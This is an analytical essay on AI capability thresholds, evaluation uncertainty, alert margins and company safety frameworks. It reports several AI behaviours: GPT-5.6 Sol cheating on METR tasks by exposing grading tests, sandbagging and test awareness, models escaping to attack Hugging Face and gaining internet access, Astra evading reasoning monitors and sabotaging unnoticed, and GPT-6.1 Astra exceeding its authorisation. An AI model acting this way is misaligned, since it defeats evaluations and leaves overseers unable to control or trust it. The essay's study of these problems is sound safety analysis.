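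Google also tracks an index built from 92 tests. Since 1 April 2026 it had risen by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, but only a few models can have appeared in so short a time, so this is weak evidence that progress has not accelerated. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

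Six weeks later, in late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis in an interview with the *Financial Times*. He credited recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors, with speeding up the company's progress, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He added that people would continue to oversee the process. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure for the size of the effect and that his remarks don't mean Gemini can develop its next version alone.

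Both accounts may be right. Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by then, and AI may have contributed more to them than to Argon. An executive competing for customers and investors also has a motive to describe progress as fast. But what he described is almost exactly what DeepMind's acceleration level covers, the use of AI to speed up AI development. If the effect is as large as he implied, it should appear in Google's index, and the company would then have to decide whether the effect is "substantial".

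Outsiders cannot make that decision themselves. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a benchmark, but a rate of progress depends on unreleased models, computing budgets and the work of hundreds of employees. Google's assessment of its own automation is one of several new "holistic" judgements in the Argon report, in which the company considers many kinds of evidence together. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi argues that such judgements work if a company has a strong safety culture and fail completely if it only wants to appear safe. He thought the three leading companies' decisions had been reasonable so far.

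Using an outside investigator partly answers the objection. METR saw that Anthropic's private estimate was less certain than its public one, which readers of the public report could not have known. thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so its conclusion is unlikely to reflect what it hoped to see. But Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say when a redaction affected a conclusion, but readers still have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

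Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors and could give others a roadmap for going faster. This is a problem for any threshold based on speed, because the most useful evidence that a company has reached it may also show others how to reach it. But it doesn't explain why the public report in August had to leave out how close the estimate was to two, since competitors could learn very little from a single number about how to copy the result. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

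## Where should the test cut-off lie when measurement is uncertain?

A test cut-off bases a decision on a score, but the score may greatly understate or overstate what the model can do. Some of these errors are larger than the difference between one model and the next. Whoever sets the cut-off has to decide how much margin to leave for error, and in which direction.

### Why a score can be too low

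Weak elicitation is the simplest reason a model scores too low. The model may lack the right tools, prompts or computing time, or it may refuse to answer. GPT-Rosalind-6, which is Astra with fewer refusals, scored 15 points higher than Astra on OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, so Astra's score understated the underlying model's ability by that much.

Testers can count how often a model refuses, but they can't easily tell how much better it would have done with other tools or a more skilled user. CSIS lists tools and user skill among the factors that substantially change results. Google tries to test its models with the kinds of software and computing time that people would use to build real systems with them.

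A model may also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back on tests, and says that METR has improved its automated monitors for catching this. Individual cases are usually ambiguous. When GPT-6.2's biology scores fell slightly, thezvi worried that the model might be sandbagging, though mostly because sandbagging worries him in general. A small drop could also be due to chance.

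Scores alone rarely reveal sandbagging. Suppose a model could answer 80% of the questions on a test but deliberately gets a quarter of those wrong. It scores 60%, the same as an honest model that knows less. The score would reveal the sandbagging only if it were well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

Models that recognise a test may not behave as they would elsewhere, which can distort tests of both their abilities and what they tend to do. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than it did for GPT-6 Astra, which thezvi already considered highly aware of being tested. In OpenAI's simulation with decoy systems, Astra's attack rate was 0%, compared with 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra is more restrained or that it recognised the decoys.

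### Why a score can be too high

Training on the test, or on something close to it, inflates a model's score. This may be why Astra scored 100% on old browser flaws but reportedly only 39% on newer ones. Testers can avoid the problem by using new material, but each new set goes out of date when developers train the next model.

Test tasks can also be easier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's time horizon tests for this, citing differences that METR acknowledges. Software marks every answer, so the model needs little judgement about what counts as a good result. The model never has to work with or against anyone else, resources such as money or computing time are seldom scarce, and few tasks carry a penalty for a single mistake.

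Data from inside AI companies suggest that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the tasks that AI agents can do at work. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeed on 46% of research tasks that would take people two to four hours, which implies a 50% time horizon of about three hours or less. In February, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on its benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons at an 80% success rate and calculates that those from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one implied by Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful, because OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take people, whereas METR timed people on many of its own. But with a gap this large, a model will probably exceed a benchmark cut-off well before it can do the corresponding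 job.

### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can make a score almost meaningless, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

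The model's time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The shortest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The longest is nearly seven working weeks. If a developer had set a test cut-off at 24 hours (an invented figure), the same set of attempts would place the model below it by METR's usual method and above it by the other two.

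Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed every time without cheating, although it could sometimes have solved the task. Counting cheating as success assumes that it would have succeeded every time. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several long tasks, which were the most informative ones, so the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The true figure probably lies between 11.3 and 270 hours, but it could be lower if METR failed to detect some of the cheating.

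The best way to score cheating also depends on the threshold. Extracting hidden source code doesn't show that a model can write software, but a hacker could use that skill. A tester interested in cyberattacks might therefore credit an attempt that a tester interested in AI research would mark as a failure.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion is reasonable for a threshold as high as Critical, which requires a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold speed-up. The same evidence would be much weaker if the threshold were close to the model's actual level. The trend is also least reliable as evidence about models that break it, which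 are the most important ones to catch.

### Tests that every model passes

A low score can rule out a dangerous ability only if a model with that ability would have scored higher. Once a test is saturated, no new model gets a low score, so the test can no longer rule anything out.

Saturation causes problems before models reach full marks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, so that the model's ability lies between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its upper limit. The 95% interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to the test being nearly saturated.

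Much the same happened on a test in which models answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives Astra a horizon between eight minutes and an hour. The range is wide because the model is close to saturating the test. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers' median forecast had been that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Astra passed that level in 2026, even at the low end of the range.

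Models can saturate a harder test in less time than it took to build. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest test yet, which simulates a company network with no deliberately planted route of attack. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

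AISI stressed that the results show only the models' minimum ability. A median run cost $168, so an attacker could afford many more attempts than AISI made. The Zero Energy test can still rule out this level of ability in a weaker model, such as one from a developer behind the leaders, but another perfect score from a leading model would add very little information.

METR has responded by adding tasks that take much longer or require more judgement. In one of them, models have to design new tests of AI, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models can still improve a lot on a test like this, but experts have to mark it, which takes time and makes the result partly a matter of opinion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment,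 Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

With a single cut-off, a developer has to conclude that a model has or lacks an ability even when the evidence supports neither conclusion. The developer can instead use two cut-offs, ruling the ability out if the score is below the lower one, ruling it in if the score is above the upper one, and treating any score in between as inconclusive.

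Confidence intervals can help show whether a model is above or below a cut-off. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. The upper end is under six hours, which would put the model below the hypothetical 24-hour level. By METR's usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is 5 to 40 hours, which includes 24, so the model could be on either side. METR's estimate for Anthropic is just as inconclusive, because the company's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times.

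A 95% interval doesn't account for the chance that testers failed to elicit a model's full capability or missed some cheating. METR also treats the human completion times as exact when it calculates its intervals, and ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that this makes them somewhat too narrow. The lower cut-off therefore needs to be further from the threshold than the interval alone would suggest.

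Different tests suit the two purposes. In the invented example below, a developer estimates before testing that a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. The last two columns show how that probability changes after each result.

| Test | Models with the ability that pass | Models without it that pass | Probability after a fail | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | 0.6% | 29% |
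| Hard | 50% | 2% | 11% | 86% |
| Saturated | 100% | 100% | No model fails | 20% |

Failing the easy test almost rules the ability out, because nearly every model that has the ability passes, but passing is only weak evidence of it. Passing the hard test is strong evidence of the ability, but failing doesn't rule it out, because half of the dangerous models fail. The saturated test provides no evidence either way. METR's template for smaller developers follows this logic by putting cheap benchmarks before an expensive trial.

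### How early the alarm should sound

Ability keeps growing between tests, so a model may cross the threshold before the developer finds out. An alert threshold is an earlier cut-off that leaves time to respond. Google designs its alert thresholds to show when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment.

As an illustration, suppose that ability doubles every four months and that a developer tests its models every three. Between two tests, ability grows by a factor of

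2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68

A model just below the alert threshold at one test should not exceed the capability threshold by the next. The alert threshold should therefore be 1/1.68, or about 59%, of the capability threshold.

Outsiders may also get more out of the model than the developer's own testers did. If they could elicit 1.5 times as much ability, the developer would have to set the alert at 1/(1.68 × 1.5), or about 40%, of the threshold. For the invented threshold of 24 hours, the alert would be at about 9.5 hours with this allowance and about 14 hours without it. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours would therefore trigger the alert only if the developer had made the allowance.

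Even these alerts leave no time to build safeguards. If that takes another two months, the developer has to allow for five months of growth, and the alert falls to 42%, or 28% with the allowance for outsiders. With monthly tests and safeguards already prepared, the alert could rise to 84%, or 56% with the same allowance. Google can test more often or move its alert thresholds if faster progress makes its safety buffer too small. It also checks new versions of a model for large changes in ability after training, sometimes with a lighter set of tests.

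The calculation assumes smooth growth, but ability tends to increase in jumps. Lee points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Smooth growth would have produced an increase of about 40% in that time. Some of the difference may be noise, but a developer that expects such jumps needs a lower alert threshold.

"59% of the threshold" has no clear meaning for most exams, because a score of 80% can't double. Time horizons can, but a doubling doesn't always represent the same improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates METR's results for 26 models and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a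 threshold were at 30 minutes, an alert at 59% would be at about 18 minutes, and a slightly better model could pass both at once. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with task length, so the method should work better there.

### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI, with Astra, have both taken precautions because they could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. Applied literally, this rule would cover nearly every model, since nobody can rule out a one-in-a-million chance. The rule needs to specify how likely it must be that a model has reached the threshold before precautions apply. The right probability depends on how harmful it would be to take unnecessary precautions or to miss a model that has reached the threshold.

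Suppose, again as an illustration, that safeguards cost 1 unit even when they turn out to be needless, and that missing a threshold costs 20. If p is the probability that the model has reached the threshold, going without safeguards has an expected cost of 20 × p. Safeguards are worth their cost when

20 × p > 1

or when p is above 5%. A developer should then act even if it is 90% sure that the model is harmless.

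An informative test is useful here only if its result can change the decision about safeguards. In the table above, a model that fails the hard test still has an 11% chance of having the ability, so the developer needs safeguards whether the model passes or fails. Failing the easy test lowers the probability to 0.6%, which is low enough to change the decision.

The 5% figure depends on the cost of safeguards and the damage from a missed threshold, about which people disagree. If safeguards prevent only half of the harm, the developer should act at 10% instead. If a company pays the whole cost of the safeguards but would bear only a quarter of that damage, it gains from acting only above 20%. Between 5% and 20%, safeguards would benefit the public but leave the company worse off.

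One drawback of treating models as dangerous until tests show otherwise is that a company with poor tests would have to treat all its models this way, whatever they can do. More companies will be in this position as tests saturate. The ratings would also become less informative, because customers couldn't tell whether a model at a given level has the ability or whether nobody could show that it doesn't. And vaccine researchers might lose access to a model that was never dangerous.

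If restrictions apply only once a dangerous capability is proven, the company with the worst tests faces the fewest restrictions. Under a precautionary rule, a company must keep costly safeguards until tests convincingly show that the capability is low, so it has a reason to pay for better tests. This incentive disappears where no adequate test is possible, as with a model's ability to design new biological weapons, so doubts about that ability could last for years.

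The problem is smaller if the rule applies to the developer's overall probability, based on all the evidence, instead of to one test. METR's time horizon data could not show how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, but the other evidence made the Critical level unlikely. GPT-6.2's biology rating is a closer case. OpenAI rated it High, and thezvi doubted that it belonged at Critical but was not confident that it didn't. If that uncertainty amounts to a 10% chance that it belonged at Critical, the illustrative rule would require the safeguards for that level.

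Developers could also use separate ratings for models that have reached the threshold and models that might have. A rating of "not ruled out" would bring the same safeguards as "reached", but customers and officials could see that the developer is unsure. The rating would include a date for the next test, because a precaution with no deadline can become permanent without anyone having to defend it.

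### What an honest report would contain

METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example. METR gave all three time horizons, explained how it obtained them, described some of the cheating, and told readers not to rely on any of the figures. A company that published only the usual estimate of 11.3 hours would have followed METR's standard method but still misled its readers.

Readers also need to know whether the result could have been different. A report should give the number of hard tasks that the model failed, since a model that failed none may be far more capable than its score suggests. It should describe the tools, computing time and number of attempts that testers allowed, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If it was, the score is only a minimum estimate of the model's capability. Fithian recommends publishing time horizons with plots that help readers judge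 how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. The report should also include refusals and signs that the model recognised the test.

Reports should also disclose who could change or withhold the findings. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In its report on Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

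Such a table shows readers how much is missing but does not let them check the conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report on Anthropic "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR and found the results alarming, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

Without revealing secrets, companies could also disclose the probability they assign to a model having reached the threshold. "We cannot rule it out" could mean 2% or 40%, and the right response to each may differ. Numbers would also let outsiders check a company's judgement. If it gave a 20% probability for each of 30 models, and better tests later showed that 15 had reached the threshold, outsiders would know that its estimates had been far too low.

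## What happens when a model reaches a threshold?

When a developer finds that a model has reached a capability threshold, it has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to allow further training, internal use or release. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each judge this risk by rules they wrote themselves.

### The companies' rules

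OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version, so the April 2025 version still seems to be in force. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no posts between 7 October and 9 November. The company published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, but that post describes what it does at each stage of a model's life. The latest known version of Google's framework dates from April 2026.

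| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Further training | A model at Critical needs safeguards | The model's weights need adequate security |
| Internal use | A model at Critical needs safeguards | The weights need adequate security; at the AI research levels, high-risk uses also need an acceptable residual risk |
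| Release | A model at High or Critical needs safeguards | The weights need adequate security, and the residual risk must be acceptable |
| Acceptable residual risk | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The increase in the likelihood of harm is at "an acceptable level" |

OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations. Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name the person or committee with the final say, so outsiders would struggle to know whom to hold responsible for a bad decision. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

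Neither OpenAI nor Google gives a number for acceptable risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. But ailabwatch objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Without a numerical limit, like the limit on failures that an aircraft designer has to meet, it is much harder to prove that a company was wrong to call a risk acceptable.

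Test results for safeguards are also difficult to turn into a level of risk. In OpenAI's tests of whether a model can be tricked into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI therefore uses several layers of protection, including filters for misuse and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. Suppose, as an invented example, that monitoring detects 95% of successful attempts and OpenAI closes the account each time. An attacker who keeps trying then has a 5% chance per account of getting an answer undetected. With twenty accounts, the chance of getting at least one undetected answer is 64%. The remaining risk in this example depends heavily on how easily one person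 can open twenty accounts, which no test of the model can measure.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has relied on risk reports, which assess the danger from its models, and on roadmaps for improving its safeguards. Like the other two companies, Anthropic decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it has let METR review some of its reasoning.

### Before release

The three companies' thresholds began mainly as rules about release, but a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. If so, the company had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to the test. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring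 the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do.

For biology, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before release. It argues that background checks and limits on access already deal with the risk of employees misusing a model. That is a reasonable answer to that risk, but it does not address the risk of a model attacking something without being asked.

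Google has a separate Tracked Capability Level for that danger. A model reaches it if its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. If a model is skilled at cyberattacks but Google judges it to be below this level, Google's rules would require strong security for the model's weights but no extra safeguards on what employees do with it.

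Since the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

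An hour is fast compared with the 12 hours within which Astra took control of a hardened operating system, but a single unauthorised action, such as sending a password to an outside server, takes seconds. The monitoring is also expensive, adding about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, by OpenAI's estimate.

On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a flaw in the settings of its restricted network to gain limited internet access, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarises OpenAI's account of 18 November. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

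The same account describes how the protections change as a model moves towards release. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation, and its training environments have no live connection to the internet. Isolation is weaker once staff start using the model for their work, because they can give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra had to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before internal use. After release, the company also has to guard against misuse by outsiders.

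OpenAI may eventually apply such rules to all leading models, whatever threshold they have reached. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, states that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches Critical. A company following the stricter rule would not have to detect a dangerous ability before taking precautions, so underestimating a model would matter less.

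OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. When it wrote this, it was still working on a framework of rules for them.

### When rivals are less careful

A model can reach a threshold and still face weaker requirements because of what other companies have done. Google allows for this when deciding whether to release a model and how well to protect its weights. It may accept less security than it recommends if comparable models have weaker protection.

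Google's reason is that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. If a thief can steal an equally capable model from a company with poor security, Google's expensive security measures protect its own business but hardly make the public safer.

The argument depends on conditions that can change after release. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model helps 100 people a year carry out attacks, and Google's model would help only ten. If those ten would otherwise have used the rival's model, Google's release adds no attacks. But if the rival then improves its safeguards so that its model helps only five people, many of the other 95 may turn to Google's model, now the easier one to misuse. Google says it may update its assessments as it monitors a released model, and mentions incidents as a reason, but it does not explicitly promise to do so when a rival improves its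 safeguards. If the rival has published its model's weights, Google can keep making the argument indefinitely, because nobody can recall the copies.

OpenAI's adjustment clause is narrower than Google's. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, so outsiders should at least know when a competitor has influenced a decision. Under Google's rules, another developer's similar model could change the decision without anyone outside the company finding out.

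Anthropic changed its position most. In its original policy, it promised to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

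That is a serious argument against one company pausing alone, but it also weakens the original purpose of a threshold, which was to commit the company before competition made commitment difficult. If three developers are close together, none has a significant lead, so none meets the condition for pausing, even though this is when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest.

Companies have nevertheless paused without such a promise. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and for 11 days in September, while its competitors carried on. These pauses show that a leading developer can withstand a pause long enough to repair a known fault. They are weaker evidence about whether one would stop for six months, or for as long as it took to solve a problem with no known solution.

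A company can also weaken its rules by removing a threshold. OpenAI's 2023 framework had thresholds for persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped them, and the company treated persuasion largely as a problem for society to handle by other means. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that argument for moderate abilities but rejects it for the highest ones, because society could not cope with the level of persuasion that OpenAI had once called Critical. It argues that a framework exists to track a risk "long before" it becomes a problem. Google still has a threshold for manipulation, so a very persuasive model would require a formal decision at Google but not under OpenAI's framework.

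### Two precautions: Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, even though the model had fallen well short of the cut-off in the planning trial. A company therefore need not base its decision on a test cut-off alone. The same discretion would also let it excuse a model that had exceeded a cut-off, so although Anthropic's decision in 2025 is reassuring, outsiders can infer little from it about how the company will use its discretion next time.

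Anthropic gave up fairly little by taking precautions in this case. It could still sell the model to the public, and the new safeguards mostly affected a narrow group of questions about dangerous weapons. A company may find such a rule harder to follow when it would have to give up a product.

OpenAI took a similar step on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. As a precaution, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done with any earlier model. Misuse is harder to restrict in a programming model than in a biology case, because the skills that customers pay for are close to those an attacker needs. A request to find the flaws in a program can look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker.

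The early rating gave OpenAI more time to develop safeguards than it would have had if it had waited for proof that a model was at High. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February. For GPT-5.6, it added detectors that examine the model's internal activity and searched intensively for jailbreaks. When it concluded six months later that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it already had a system to improve.

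But the rating did not prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had designed most of these protections for customers, and the models that escaped were running without them, so precautions taken at one stage of a model's development or use may have no effect at another.

### Four weeks from doubt to release: GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first test of OpenAI's rules for the Critical level.

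| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical, pauses work on Astra that lacks stricter security, and extends monitoring to all use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run, which is for future versions of Astra |
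| 1 September | It places Astra at Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

The first decision went further than the evidence strictly required, because OpenAI acted before confirming the rating. On 18 August, OpenAI still had many training and testing jobs to move to more secure systems, and it gave priority to safety work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also voluntarily told the US government about the delay.

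The order of events also shows a weakness in the rule. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, but it can only learn this by testing a model that already exists. Astra had all its July capabilities before the stricter controls began. An early alert threshold or a requirement to document safety before each training run would narrow this gap.

OpenAI announced on the same day that the model had reached the Critical threshold and that it was safe to release, so nobody outside the company could examine the safeguards between the two findings. The announcement came 25 days after the first warning. That may have been long enough to put adequate safeguards in place, since OpenAI was building on existing protections, but readers of the announcement had to rely on OpenAI's own claim that the risk was now small enough.

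The safeguards limit particular functions, not the whole model. Most customers received a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers could use the advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A capability threshold can thus lead to different rules for different users of the same model, which is more flexible than simply releasing or withholding it.

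Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's restrictions on Astra also stop agencies and businesses from making some legitimate repairs to their systems, at a time when AI is making attacks more common. OpenAI expects the monitoring to interrupt some tasks that have no obvious connection with security, especially when an agent works for a long time. The strictest restriction isn't always the best, because a bank that can't use Astra to find its own flaws is somewhat less safe.

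OpenAI released Astra despite several problems, which it disclosed. It found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that Astra did these things on request and was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. However, OpenAI had just made monitoring of reasoning one of its main protections, and Astra was better than its predecessor at evading it.

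A later result suggests how incomplete an estimate of residual risk can be. Distillation, or training one model on another's output, can transfer an ability without the safeguards that limited it. The original model's private reasoning is particularly useful for this. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered such reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on average from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra with its updated safeguards.

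The test was internal and deliberately strong, so it is not evidence that real attackers did this or that anyone copied Astra's cyber skills. But refusals and account checks offer little protection against a copy that somebody else controls. The September judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient covered a model with a weakness that OpenAI cut by more than 99% within a few months.

### A problem no threshold covers: GPT-6.1 Astra

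In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do during internal tests.

OpenAI's capability thresholds could not have led to this decision. They measure what a model can do, and Astra had already reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks and gone on sale. GPT-6.1 Astra could have had the same abilities and still been more dangerous, because it was more likely to use them without permission.

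Ability and behaviour combine as the number of attackers and their chance of success do in the earlier formula. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a day, and one model oversteps its authority in one task in a million while its successor does so in one in ten thousand. The first model causes one incident a day and the second causes 100. If both can do equal damage per incident, the second is 100 times as harmful, yet both get the same rating on every test of ability.

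A company could also set a limit on behaviour, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in realistic tests. But a model's behaviour can differ between tests. Astra did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's simulation with decoys and worse in AISI's simulations, so whether it stayed within the limit could have depended on which test the company used.

Google's rules come somewhat closer to covering this case. When a model reaches the company's level for stealth and situational awareness, or one of those for AI research, Google's assessment of the residual risk includes how the model tends to behave. But a model's abilities still trigger the process, and Google hasn't stated how much bad behaviour would block a release.

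OpenAI did not hold back the whole generation. Its safety page lists an addendum to the Astra system card for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and the company published the system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. OpenAI therefore gave up one flagship release and was delayed by some weeks. The decision is evidence that a company will sometimes withhold a valuable model when no threshold requires it to, but customers, competitors and officials have no rule for predicting when this will happen again.

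### What the law requires

California and the European Union mostly require developers to set their own thresholds, publish them and act on them. Neither has a law in force that sets a level of dangerous ability at which a company must withhold a model.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. They must describe how they use their assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

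A developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it breaks a promise secretly, but it can withdraw the promise openly. The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a court could more easily find that a company had exceeded a numerical limit than that it had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

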